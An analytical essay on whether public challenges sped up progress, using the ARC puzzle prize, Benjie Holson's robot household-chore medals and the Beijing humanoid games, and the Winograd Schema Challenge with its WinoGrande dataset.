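In December 2024, a month after the contest closed, OpenAI announced that a preview of its o3 model had scored 75.7% on a hidden set of ARC puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The second score was above the 85% mark, but o3 could not have won the prize because it exceeded the computing limits and OpenAI did not publish the model.

The prize is unlikely to have caused o3. OpenAI had released o1, the first model of the same kind, in September, three months after the prize launched. That is too soon for a puzzle contest to have started that line of research. The o3 preview also made large gains in competition mathematics, programming and science questions, as one would expect from general progress.

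The prize did affect the demonstration. OpenAI had included most of the public ARC training puzzles in the model's training, spent heavily on the test, and invited the head of the ARC Prize Foundation to present the result at the launch. It would not have done this for an obscure puzzle set. The version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 scored about 53% at its medium setting. It was a different model and used much less computing per puzzle, so the gap between the two scores does not show how much training on the public puzzles had helped.

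The table lists the best contest entries and the best general models in separate columns. The columns are only roughly comparable, because the entries and models were tested on different hidden sets and the general models could spend far more on each puzzle. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the contest allowance as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

| Date | Version | Best contest entry | Best general model |
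|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | 20% | 0% (GPT-3) |
| Early 2024 | 1 | 33% | about 5% (GPT-4o, released in May) |
| End of 2024 | 1 | 55.5% | 75.7%, or 87.5% with more computing (o3 preview) |
| November 2025 | 2 | 24% | 45% (Gemini 3 Deep Think) |
| February 2026 | 2 | no contest running | 84.6% (updated Gemini 3 Deep Think) |
| March 2026 | 3 | contest just opened | below 1% |

The second version of the ARC puzzles came out in March 2025, with the same coloured grids but harder rules. Each puzzle had been solved by at least two members of the public. *ARC Prize 2025* records 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries in that year's contest, about as many as the year before. The best entry scored 24%. AI companies' general models started in the low single figures and passed 80% in under a year, so on this version the companies' research overtook the contest by a wide margin.

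By the end of 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were all reporting ARC scores for their new models. A laboratory that expects journalists to quote its score has a reason to improve it, even if it never enters the contest or wants the prize money. The farm machinery medals seem to have had the same effect on inventors who did not compete. The prize therefore also influenced the results in the column for general models.

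### Familiarity with the format

The organisers found signs of this influence when they tested Gemini 3 Deep Think in late 2025. Their software presents each grid as rows of digits, and their instructions did not mention ARC or say that the digits stood for colours. Yet the model's written reasoning used the right colour names, with 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The organisers concluded that the model's training data must contain a good deal of ARC material. They described this as a new kind of overfitting, which is when a system's test score overstates the ability the test is meant to measure.

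This does not imply that the model had seen the hidden puzzles, but it had probably seen many like them, since hundreds are public and developers can generate more by computer. Chollet had designed the test so that practice would not help, but the format is no longer unfamiliar to a model trained on thousands of grid puzzles. It is unknown how many of the 84.6 points came from practice, and hiding the questions cannot settle this, because practice with the format still helps on questions the model has not seen.

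The organisers changed the format completely in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes the third version, in which the system plays small turn-based games without instructions. It has to explore, work out the goal, and reach it without using many more moves than a person would. People could solve every game, and the leading AI models scored below 1%. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported $2 million in prizes for the 2026 contests and called the first two versions effectively saturated, largely because of the software that developers had built around the models.

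The new games require skills that the grids did not, such as exploring and remembering a long series of moves, and wasted moves lower the score heavily. A system could therefore have fully earned its score on the grids and still fail at the games, so the fall from over 80% to under 1% does not prove that the earlier scores came only from practice.

Developers adapted to these too. By 29 July 2026, a system called Tycho had scored 100% on the public games at a cost of $2,986, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. It combines a general model with software that writes a working simulation of each game, checks the simulation against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. Tycho belongs in both columns of the table, since it needed a strong general model and people who set out to beat this particular test. Its makers could also study the public games in advance. Only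 the hidden games count for the prize, and ARC Prize (2026) says that nobody can memorise them. That is true of the individual games, as it was of the hidden grids, but keeping them hidden offers less protection against developers who build thousands of similar games for their models to practise on.

Progress on the third version is harder to track because the testing conditions have changed. By September 2026, ARC Prize was running models with software that let them carry notes through a game or preserve their earlier reasoning. A better score may come from the model or from this software, and researchers can distinguish the two only by rerunning older models with the same software.

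### A fairer test for the puzzle prize

Before-and-after comparisons give strong evidence that the ARC prize raised the scores of contest entries in 2024, moderate evidence that it led to some new methods, and weak evidence that it enabled general models to solve the puzzles sooner. If it did speed up general models, the gain on the first version was probably months at most, because the reasoning models that passed the test were already in development.

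A fair comparison would need a second, unpublicised set of puzzles, without coloured grids, that were just as easy for people and just as hard for the AI systems of 2019. If o3 and Gemini improved as much on those puzzles as on ARC, general progress would explain the gains. If they improved much less, the difference would be a fair estimate of how much ARC's fame helped, through practice material and attention. ARC may also have led laboratories to work harder on reasoning of every kind, but the comparison would miss that effect because it would raise both scores.

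Old language models don't deteriorate as the vehicles of 2004 do, and many from before the prize can still be downloaded. Someone could therefore write the comparison puzzles today and test each year's models on them. None of the old models could have been trained on these puzzles, because the puzzles didn't exist yet. Newer models would need to be tested straight away, before the new puzzles also became well known.

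## Robot household chores: how a named task becomes training material

Physical Intelligence published details about the household chores on Benjie Holson's list, including how much data it collected and how a model without robot pretraining did on the same chores. Those figures help separate the list's contribution from that of general progress. By contrast, nobody outside OpenAI and Google knows how much practice on ARC puzzles added to their models' scores.

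### Fifteen chores

Holson wrote his list in September 2025 because the first World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing a month earlier, had disappointed him. Robots there had boxed and run races, but Holson thought people wanted robots to do chores. Some robots could already fold laundry, but he argued that folding happened to suit the methods of the time, and he looked for chores that would require new methods.

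Holson saw several weaknesses in those methods. The person steering a robot through a task couldn't feel the forces on its wrists, and couldn't do much with its fingers except open and close them. Robot hands had almost no sense of touch. From videos, he guessed that robots were precise only to within 1 to 3 centimetres. These limits don't matter much for folding a towel, but he expected them to matter for most of these chores.

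| Chore | Medal | What Holson thought it required |
|---|---|---|
| Go through a push door with a round knob | Bronze | Gripping and twisting hard while moving the whole body |
| Go through a self-closing push door with a lever | Silver | Moving forward while the door pushes back |
| Go through a self-closing pull door with a lever | Gold | A second limb to hold the door, or a lot of speed |
| Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Bronze | A longer job with some two-handed pulling |
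| Turn a sock inside out | Silver | Reaching inside and pinching the fabric |
| Hang up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out | Gold | Fastening a button, and a strong hand small enough for a sleeve |
| Clean a window with spray and paper towels | Bronze | A strong finger that moves separately |
| Make a peanut butter sandwich | Silver | Adjusting the grip on a knife, then holding it firmly |
| Turn the right key from a ring in a lock | Gold | Moving the key into position within the hand |
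| Roll up matched socks | Bronze | Dexterity, with little force |
| Use a dog-waste bag | Silver | Sliding the bag open between the fingertips |
| Peel an orange without tools | Gold | High force and high precision at once |
| Wipe a counter with a wet sponge | Bronze | Hands that survive a splash |
| Clean peanut butter off its own hand | Silver | Hands that survive a thorough wash |
| Wash a greasy pan | Gold | Coping with water, soap and grease together |

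To win a medal, a team had to send Holson an uncut video, at normal speed, of a general-purpose robot doing the chore by itself. The robot could have wheels instead of legs, and it could take up to ten times as long as Holson had. The first team to succeed won, but Holson also accepted later challengers who were at least 25% faster than the current winner.

Holson told Scientific American that he had expected robots to complete some bronze chores in the first month or two, silver and gold ones over the next six months, and the hardest in a year or a year and a half. But in his original post, he had estimated that the dress shirt was three to ten years away.

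### Ten chores or eleven

IHMC Robotics won the first medal with a robot that went through the round-knob door in 18 seconds, as Holson recorded on 16 October. Sunday Robotics won the bronze for rolling up socks. On 22 December, Physical Intelligence published videos of its robots doing most of the remaining tasks.

Scientific American counted eleven successes for Physical Intelligence, but the company counted ten. The counts differ because the company's robot peeled the orange with a tool, which broke Holson's rules. It used the tool because its grippers could not peel an orange unaided. The company did not attempt the dress shirt because the grippers were too wide to fit inside a sleeve.

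Even some of the ten departed from the rules. Holson wanted someone to drop the keys into the robot's hand, which then had to work the right key into position. Physical Intelligence's robot instead picked the key up from a table and turned it round with its two grippers, an easier task that left out the skill Holson was asking for. The company also did some chores with a robot that could not move around the room, though this probably made little difference to spreading peanut butter.

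In his second post, Holson listed the chores that were still open: the self-closing push door, the dress shirt, the orange without a tool, and the key with one hand. The push door is an odd one to remain, because Physical Intelligence's robot had already gone through the harder pull door. The same robot could probably have learned the push door quickly, but a silver medal would have added little to a gold, so probably nobody bothered to film it.

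### From a chore to a set of recordings

The robots learned these chores by a method called learning from demonstration. The team sets up the chore, with a sink, a greasy pan and a rule for what counts as clean. A person then steers the robot through it, either by moving a second pair of arms that the robot copies or by using a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers. According to Holson, a typical activity lasts 10 to 30 seconds, and the person repeats it hundreds of times.

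During each repetition, a computer records the camera images and the movements the person commands. Each moment becomes a training example, with the image as the input and the person's next movement as the correct output. The team trains a neural network on these examples until the network can predict the movements. Finally, the team films the robot carrying out the network's predictions with nobody steering.

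Physical Intelligence started with a pretrained vision-language-action model, which takes in images and instructions and produces robot movements. It used recordings of Holson's chores only for fine-tuning. A network trained from scratch would have to learn what a sink is from the same few hundred repetitions that teach it to wash a pan.

Training a robot to turn a sock inside out took about eight hours of data. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* reports 176 demonstrations, which would average just under three minutes each, including the time to reset the sock.

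A public list makes the first step easier. Holson had already chosen the objects, fixed how each chore should start and finish, and filmed himself doing it, so a team that wanted a medal knew exactly what to record.

Holson had thought pressing a knife into bread or a key into a lock would require force sensors, but Physical Intelligence used only cameras. A camera close to the fingers shows the gripper's rubber bending and the bread flattening under the knife, and the network can learn to respond to these changes. The newsletter post *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes Holson's reaction, in which he said he had picked chores he thought current methods could not do and admitted he was wrong about the need for force feedback, many-fingered hands and specially waterproofed robots.

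Holson described the list as part challenge and part prediction. He correctly predicted that somebody would soon do the chores, but he was wrong that most of them would need new methods. His choice of tasks therefore explains part of the quick success, even though he was trying to choose hard ones.

### Dividing the credit

Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded 52% of the time on average. Their average task progress, which gives partial credit for unfinished attempts, was 72%. The model without robot pretraining, which completed none of the chores, averaged 9% progress.

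The results don't justify crediting robot pretraining with 63 of the 72 points and the chore recordings with the other nine, because Physical Intelligence did not report how its pretrained model did without any chore recordings. If that model had also scored near zero, the same arithmetic would give nearly all the credit to the recordings. In that case, the points could not be divided between the two, because each would be nearly useless without the other.

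Most chores needed under nine hours of data, so ten or eleven of them would need roughly 100 hours, which a few operators could collect in a couple of weeks. The company wrote that this was "not a focused research project" and that most of the work was collecting data. The large-scale pretraining was harder to reproduce, and the company had done it for general use.

### What the list moved

The list therefore probably sped up the demonstrations but not the underlying capability. Physical Intelligence had a model that could learn new chores quickly, and Holson supplied chores that the company had not picked, which made the test more convincing. Without his list, some team would probably have filmed a robot folding an inside-out T-shirt fairly soon, because laundry videos were already popular. It seems less likely that anyone would have filmed a robot using a dog-waste bag, so the list may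 have brought that demonstration forward by years.

Some of the chores were already close to being solved when Holson wrote the list. He had previously programmed a general-purpose robot to go through a pull door, but it took more than four minutes and needed a special doorstop, so the attempt would not have qualified.

One objection is that the necessary model may not have existed in September. Physical Intelligence released one model in April 2025, announced a version of its successor on 17 November, and used the newer generation for the chores. If only that generation could learn them, the capability may have arrived after Holson's post. But a company is unlikely to develop a new general model in two months just to win medals. Physical Intelligence could settle the question by fine-tuning its April model on the same recordings. If that model did nearly as well, the capability existed before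 the list.

Holson asked for only one good video, so a 52% success rate is enough for a medal, though far too low for a product. A robot that succeeds half the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in five attempts, and one that succeeds a tenth of the time will probably succeed within seven.

The shirt sleeve is better evidence against the argument. Physical Intelligence wrote that it should fix the width of its gripper in the next hardware version. If the dress shirt prompts that change, the list will have affected what the robots can do. But a slimmer gripper would be useful for many other jobs, so the company might have made one anyway.

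A direct test would be to fine-tune the same model on fifteen similar chores that nobody had named, with the same amount of data for each. A success rate near 52% would suggest that the company had not adapted its methods to Holson's list. A much lower rate would suggest that it had, or that Holson's chores were easier than they looked.

### Faster robots and a harder list

In April 2026, the Chinese company Robotera announced that it had beaten Physical Intelligence on three of the chores, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). Its robot peeled the orange without a tool, which nobody had done when Holson wrote his second post. Machine Heart gives the time as 1 minute 47 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 46 seconds for Physical Intelligence's robot, which used a tool. Robotera's robot completed the sock task in 64 seconds after training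 on 120 demonstrations.

The team completed the key task in 49 seconds, against 66 for Physical Intelligence. Under Holson's rule, a challenger had to be 25% faster, which meant a time of 49.5 seconds. The team seems to have kept working until it just beat the published threshold, though this may be a coincidence. Neither outlet reports a ruling from Holson, so these claims are weaker evidence than the medals.

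GMT8 Press described Holson's blog post as a global competition. Such publicity is probably worth more to a young company than the medal, as it was to Victorian makers of farm machinery.

Another robot company, Figure, released videos of its Helix 02 model soon after Physical Intelligence's result, and the newsletter that quoted Holson hinted that the timing was deliberate. In the main demonstration, a robot performed 61 actions in a row over four minutes, using touch sensors and cameras in its palms. Figure could not have built all that in a few weeks, so rivalry can at most have affected the timing of the release.

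Holson's second list is harder, and several of its tasks require speed as well as dexterity.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs | Catch a thrown egg | Fry an egg and put it on a plate | Separate the yolk using the shell |
| Tools | Clean up a large ketchup spill | Hammer in a nail | Wind up and throw a yo-yo |
| Bedroom | Make a bed | Put on a fitted sheet | Put on a duvet cover |
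| Fingertips | Open a granola bar | Turn to page 67 of a paperback | Sort a hand of five cards |
| Whole body | Carry a coffee table through a door with a person | Take out the rubbish | Get into a car and buckle up |

Holson added the ketchup because readers had complained that a robot could pass the earlier cleaning tasks by just waving a sponge. This time the robot must leave no residue. He also dropped the rule that videos must run at normal speed, joking that getting robot companies to follow it was impossible.

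Holson names no winners in his post on the second list. This is only weak evidence that nobody has succeeded, because his first post still names only IHMC, although Physical Intelligence did far more of the chores. There is better evidence for hammering nails, which robots struggled with at the second World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, according to Nature's *'Robot Olympics' reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026). Naming that task had not made it easy, even though robot companies had good reason to follow Holson's lists by then.

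### Beijing, 2025 and 2026

The Beijing games included sports as well as practical work, and the sports results improved greatly in a year. The table combines figures from Beijing Daily's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Underway in Beijing* (2026) and Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026).

| Event | Best official result, 2025 | Best result, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
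| 100 metres | 21.50 seconds | 8.64 seconds |
| 1,500 metres | 6 minutes 34.40 seconds | 2 minutes 21.64 seconds |
| Standing high jump | 0.96 metres | 2.88 metres |
| Long jump | 1.25 metres | over 7 metres |

The 2025 sprint time of 21.50 seconds is misleading because it is very probably an adjusted time. Teams could steer their robots by remote control that year, and the organisers multiplied the times of autonomous robots by 0.8 to compensate. Yu (2025), in *Humanoid Robots Sprint in Beijing*, reports that two remote-controlled robots from the Chinese company Unitree finished in 22.08 and 24.53 seconds, but that the autonomous Tiangong robot won because of the multiplier. Tiangong would have won without the multiplier if it had actually run 21.50 seconds. If 21.50 is the adjusted time, the robot took about 26.9 seconds. The Unitree robots had been faster in the semi-finals, at nearly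 20 seconds.

In 2026, the organisers required sprinters to run autonomously, so the 8.64-second time needs no adjustment. The best autonomous time fell from about 27 seconds to under 9. The best time of any kind fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, even though remote control was no longer allowed. According to Huanqiu (2025), Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said in 2025 that his robots could run without remote control but that the team had used it for speed.

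A Unitree operator told reporters in 2025 that the company's robot in the 1,500 metres had no special modifications. It was the same model that had danced on television that year. By 2026, teams were building robots specially for the track. According to Yicai's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* (2026), Unitree spent just over three months developing one with a top speed of 12.66 metres per second and showed it publicly days before the contest.

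Engineers made the fastest robots faster partly by removing components. Scott Walter, who researches robotics for an investment fund, told Live Science (*Faster than Usain Bolt?*, 2026) that the record-breakers were lighter because they had no hands or wrists and fewer joints elsewhere. They could accelerate in a straight line but could not stop without crashing. AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026) reports that the winner and several others hit a padded barrier after the final, and staff put out the sparking machines with fire extinguishers.

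The contest probably led to fast robot sprinters sooner, because a robot that can run but cannot stop or hold anything has little other use. Earlier times seem to support this. Boston 25 News' *2,000 humanoid robots take part in robot olympics* (2026) gives the 2022 record for a two-legged robot as 24.73 seconds, so times fell by only about five seconds in the three years up to the first contest and by about eleven in the year after it. But few teams had tried to build a sprinter before 2025, so the slow early progress may reflect a lack of interest more than a lack of ability.

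Robots were also close to the target before the second contest began. In February 2026, the makers of a humanoid called Bolt announced a peak speed of 10 metres per second (China Daily, *World's fastest humanoid robot unveiled, given Usain Bolt namesake*, 2026). index.vn's *Chinese humanoid robot runs 100 meters in 10 seconds* reports that Wang predicted a time under ten seconds by the middle of the year. The first contest may have encouraged that work too, so nobody can tell how much of it would have happened without the Beijing contests.

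### Why the housework lagged

The organisers first held the household event in 2026, so it has no earlier score for comparison. Observers who said that the practical events lagged were judging how well the robots worked, not how fast they had improved. Some robots did well at simple office jobs, such as arranging nameplates and shredding paper. But after the games, *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (Fung, 2026) still found no robot that could reliably do laundry from start to finish.

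The household event was much closer to real housework than Holson's list. According to Global Times' *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (2026), 38 teams entered. Each robot worked in a Beijing apartment, where it had to tidy a living room, fold clothes, and wash and hang laundry. It also had to stop to bring in a parcel and then return to its work. If a person intervened at any stage, the judges treated the whole run as remote-controlled and halved its weight.

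Long jobs are difficult because small risks add up. Suppose a job has 20 steps, such as gripping a towel or turning a trolley, and a robot gets each step right 95% of the time. If one mistake spoils the job, the robot will complete it only about 36% of the time. Physical Intelligence's robots had a 52% success rate per chore, in rooms that the company had set up. At that rate, they would complete three chores in a row only about 14% of the time. This explains how robots could do most of Holson's chores in December and still struggle with housework in August.

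A robot can sometimes recover from a mistake, but Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, considers recovery the hardest part. The robot has to detect that something has gone wrong and then work out what to do next.

Engineers can improve a sprinting robot more easily than one that does household chores. A slightly stronger motor or lighter leg shows up at once in the running time, and when the robot breaks, they can usually see which part failed. The blog post *Approaching robotics hardware takeoff* credits much of Unitree's success to building many robots and fixing whatever breaks. When a household robot drops a towel, the cause could be its vision, its grip or its choice of movement, and engineers may need many more attempts to find out which.

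Track robots also face few surprises, whereas cloth changes shape whenever something touches it. But unpredictability cannot be the whole explanation. Randolph (2026) reports in *The humanoid robot 'Olympics' is as ridiculous as it is impressive* that one humanoid at the 2026 games played tennis against a person. A tennis ball is still easier to predict than cloth, because it keeps its shape and follows a simple path through the air.

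Teams may also have put more effort into sprinting, since a robot that beats Usain Bolt attracts more attention worldwide than one that restocks towels. The contest results can't separate the effect of this extra effort from the effect of housework being harder. They do show that specialisation helped, because X-Humanoid, which made the winning sprinter, entered a wheeled robot with a height-adjustable torso in the practical events. If the organisers required each team to use the same robot for the sprint and the housework, the sprint times would show how much speed teams had gained by leaving off the hands.

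## Winograd schemas: a challenge met by methods built for other purposes

Credit for progress is easier to divide for the Winograd Schema Challenge than for Holson's chores. The challenge is a language test from 2011, and machines scored above 90% on it in 2019. Researchers tested language models with and without training data made because of the challenge, so we can estimate how much the models and the data each contributed.

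### The trophy and the suitcase

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Chatbots could do well on it by joking and dodging questions. Levesque proposed a multiple-choice test and named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example.

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two, where the change reverses what a pronoun refers to. The best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." People easily see that "it" is the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" becomes the suitcase. The machine gets one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and is asked what the pronoun refers to.

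The swap blocks many shortcuts. A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun will answer "the suitcase" both times, so it will be right half the time. So will a program that relies on any other clue in the words the two sentences share. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) argued that statistics about the swapped word would not help either, because words such as "given" and "received" appear in similar contexts. They expected access to a large body of English text "would likely not help much". They thought the most likely way to pass was to give a machine explicit knowledge about space, emotions and social life, and procedures for reasoning with it. They did not forbid statistical methods, but they chose not to supply any training data.

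The swap does not block every shortcut. One schema describes a tree that crashes through the roof of a house and asks what the owner must get "repaired" or "removed". People often write about repairing roofs and removing trees, so a program can answer by checking which words usually appear together. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that later researchers found this weakness in 37 of the 273 questions that became the standard test.

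### From the contest to 90%

Ernest Davis of New York University wrote most of the first collection of Winograd schemas in the summer of 2010, about three a day, in an hour's work. In 2013, specialists in commonsense reasoning met in Cyprus to find a challenge problem. The organiser, Charles Ortiz of the speech software company Nuance, recalled in IEEE Spectrum's *Winograd Schema Challenge Results* that they wanted one because neighbouring fields had them and theirs did not. In July 2014, Nuance announced a yearly contest with a grand prize of $25,000 for the first team to score 90% in each of two rounds. In *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz hoped that the contest would motivate research on common sense, but allowed that nobody might enter.

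The contest took place only once, in July 2016, after two postponements. Schemas were slow to write, so the first round used ambiguous pronouns from ordinary prose instead. Four teams entered six programs. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that the best program scored 48%, or 58% after they corrected a punctuation problem in the input. Guessing would have scored about 45%. The second round would have used actual Winograd schemas, but no team qualified, so the organisers never held it.

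One contestant explained the low turnout in a blog post, Artificial Detective's *Winograd Schema Challenge 2016 results* (2019). The organisers had announced the change of format on the contest website only weeks beforehand, and several people dropped out. Winners had to publish their methods, which probably put off large companies. Some American universities that had reported scores above 70% also stayed away. High scores from those years often came from easier or hand-picked questions. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) describes one system that scored 69% on 71 questions its designers had selected and 50% on a different set of 92.

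The prize therefore attracted little effort. The organisers offered the contest again for 2018, but by 2019 Nuance had stopped sponsoring it, according to Commonsense Reasoning, the group that ran it. When researchers passed 90% that year, the prize was no longer available.

Most of them used the 273 standard questions, on which guessing scores 50% and people usually score between 92% and 97%. The table lists the main results.

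| Date | System | Training on pronoun questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Neural network from the best contest team | Yes | 52.8% |
| 2018 | Program that searched the web for evidence | No | 57.1% |
| June 2018 | Trinh and Le's language models | No | 63.7% |
| February 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2 | No | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | Google's BERT | DPR and a generated corpus | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | Facebook's RoBERTa | WinoGrande | 90.1% |
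| May 2020 | OpenAI's GPT-3 | No | 88.3% |

The 2018 result came from *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (Trinh and Le, 2018), which used language models. These models learn from large amounts of text how probable a string of words is. Trinh and Le replaced the pronoun with each of the two nouns and chose the version the model gave a higher probability. Levesque and colleagues had expected large amounts of text to be of little use.

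### Pretraining and purpose-made data

BERT, which Google released in late 2018, learned by filling in missing words in ordinary text. In *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019), Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on two datasets that existed because of the challenge. One was the Definite Pronoun Resolution dataset (DPR), a set of 1,886 easier questions that 30 undergraduates had written for a 2012 paper with the challenge's name in its title. The other was a corpus of 2.4 million questions that Kocijan's team generated from Wikipedia. A program found passages that used the same noun twice and hid the second use, and BERT had to identify the missing noun.

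Without either dataset, BERT scored 61.9%. The generated corpus alone made no difference. DPR alone raised the score to 71.4%, and the two together raised it to 72.5%, only three more correct answers. DPR also raised the score of GPT, an older OpenAI model, from 55.3% to 67.4%.

Some of that gain probably came from learning the format of the test. BERT scored 66.3% when the team kept only one question from each DPR pair, and 70.3% with the same number of questions in complete pairs. From complete pairs, a model can learn that changing one word can reverse the answer, which matters much more in a Winograd schema than in ordinary English.

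In mid-2019 Facebook released RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer on more text. In *WINOGRANDE*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned it on DPR and, separately, on their own much larger dataset, also called WinoGrande. With their results and Kocijan's, the rise from guessing to 90.1% accuracy can be divided into four steps.

| Step | Score | Gain | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
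| Guessing | 50.0% | – | – |
| BERT with no pronoun training | 61.9% | 11.9 | Pretraining |
| BERT with DPR | 71.4% | 9.5 | Purpose-made data |
| RoBERTa with DPR | 83.1% | 11.7 | Pretraining |
| RoBERTa with WinoGrande | 90.1% | 7.0 | Purpose-made data |

By this count, pretraining accounts for 23.6 of the 40.1 points and the purpose-made data for 16.5. The split is rough because it depends on the order of the steps. Sakaguchi and colleagues gave no score for RoBERTa without pronoun training. If that score were 70%, the purpose-made data would account for about 20 points, or half the total.

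The two teams also presented the questions to their models in different ways. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) raised RoBERTa's accuracy on a reworded version of the test by 21 points just by changing how the model received each question and chose its answer (*Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*). Some of the 11.7 points in the third step may therefore have come from a better set-up rather than better pretraining.

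The challenge probably did not prompt the pretraining itself. From 2018, a version of the test was one of nine tasks in GLUE, a popular collection of language benchmarks. Kocijan's team noted in 2019 that the best overall GLUE score had risen from 0.69 to over 0.82 in a year, although no model had yet done better on the Winograd task than always giving the most common answer. Laboratories were evidently improving their models for other reasons.

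Scores on another commonsense test also suggest that most of the improvement on Winograd schemas came from general progress. In the Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA), which also dates from 2011, a system must pick which of two events is the more likely cause or result of a third. The best scores were 65% in 2011 and 76% in 2017. In 2019, Sakaguchi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on 400 COPA questions and got 86.4%. When they trained it on WinoGrande first, it got 90.6%. Machines therefore passed 90% on COPA in the same year as on the Winograd schemas, though COPA had no $25,000 prize. The comparison isn't perfect, because COPA was a public benchmark too, and the last four points came from data that the Winograd challenge had inspired.

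### How WinoGrande was made

RoBERTa had reached 89% on a reworded version of the Winograd test, but Sakaguchi and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, suspected that models were exploiting accidental patterns in the questions. So they built WinoGrande to be a much larger test with fewer such patterns.

They paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, 40 cents for each pair of sentences. To avoid repetition, each writer had to include a word from a randomly assigned how-to article. Three other people checked every question, and the team kept 53,000 of the 77,000 it collected.

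The team then used a program to remove questions with hidden patterns. The team fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions and used the result to turn each of the remaining 47,000 into a list of numbers. The program trained 64 simple classifiers to guess the answers from these numbers, each using 10,000 questions picked at random. A question counted as too easy if at least three-quarters of the classifiers that had not trained on it got it right. The program removed up to 500 of the easiest questions at a time, retrained the classifiers, and stopped when it could no longer find 500 to remove, which left 12,282 questions.

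People answered 94% of the final test questions correctly. RoBERTa scored 79.1% after training on about 41,000 questions, including the easy ones the program had rejected. It seems to have needed those easy questions. It did no better than chance when the team trained it only on the 9,248 filtered training questions, but it scored 75% after training on about 10,000 unfiltered ones.

WinoGrande thus became training data for the test it was meant to improve on. RoBERTa, trained on WinoGrande but not on the original Winograd questions, scored 90.1% on those questions. It would still not have won Nuance's prize, because it scored only 87.5% on ordinary pronoun problems like those in the contest's first round, where the pass mark was 90%.

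At the rates Sakaguchi and colleagues published, 38,000 pairs of questions at 40 cents a pair, plus three checks of each question at 3 cents a check, come to about $22,000 before the website's fees. That is nearly as much as the prize Nuance offered and never paid out. Training on these questions raised the score on the original test by seven points.

WinoGrande did not stay difficult for long either. By 2021, a larger model had scored 91% on it. In their retrospective, Kocijan and colleagues also complained that many of its questions broke Levesque's rules. In one, a waiter could not cover round tables with square tablecloths because the tablecloths "were square", and the repeated "square" gives the answer away.

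### Five warnings

Several researchers had warned the creators that a machine might pass the test without having common sense. On 5 February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce "a whole host of new and ultra-clever brute-force techniques" but no understanding. Hofstadter argued that ambiguous pronouns were only one type of problem among thousands, that clever engineers would look for tricks that solved this one, and that a prize would not persuade anyone to take on the much larger problem of understanding language.

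Two months later, Ed Hovy told Leora Morgenstern, one of the creators, that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge. In 2012, Craig Boutilier asked whether the creators would consider a program intelligent just because it had passed. In 2013, Ortiz and others suggested making programs explain their answers. In 2015, Dan Weld warned that researchers would learn to game any narrow test.

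In their retrospective, Kocijan and co-authors including Davis and Morgenstern conceded that all five critics had been right. They had assumed that a machine would need common sense to resolve these pronouns because people seem to use it. The language models of 2022 resolved the pronouns very well but still made nonsensical mistakes elsewhere. That judgment applies to the models of the time, and later, stronger models do not change what passing the challenge proved in 2019.

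The critics were right that a pass would prove little, but Hofstadter was mostly wrong about how it would happen. Researchers did spend years on methods for this one task, and these mostly failed. One reasoning program solved 84% of the schemas when a person translated the sentences into logic and supplied the background facts, but fewer than half when software did both. The successful systems relied on general pretraining, with purpose-made data added afterwards. If Hofstadter had been right about the tricks, the challenge would deserve much more credit for being solved, because nobody would have looked for them without it.

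Hovy came closer, since Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when the 2019 team reached 72.5%, and the right resources turned out to be BERT and DPR. But the retrospective exaggerates when it calls that result close to human performance and the first to be much better than chance. People score above 90%, and GPT-2 had scored 70.7% a few months earlier.

### If nobody had named the test

Without the challenge, nobody would have given these 273 questions to a machine, but we can still ask when a general model would have passed if someone had suddenly given it the test. The best evidence is the scores of models with no training on pronoun questions, which rose from 63.7% in June 2018 to 70.7% in February 2019 and 88.3% in May 2020. The last of these models, GPT-3, answered 241 questions correctly, five fewer than RoBERTa had six months earlier after training on WinoGrande.

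Between GPT-2 and GPT-3, the share of wrong answers fell from 29.3% to 11.7% in 15 months. If the share had kept falling at the same rate, it would have reached 10% in about August 2020, nine months after RoBERTa. But two scores are a weak basis for a trend, and developers release much larger models at irregular intervals. Progress also tends to slow when few questions are left to solve, particularly if some are flawed. So an untuned model might not have passed 90% until a year or two later.

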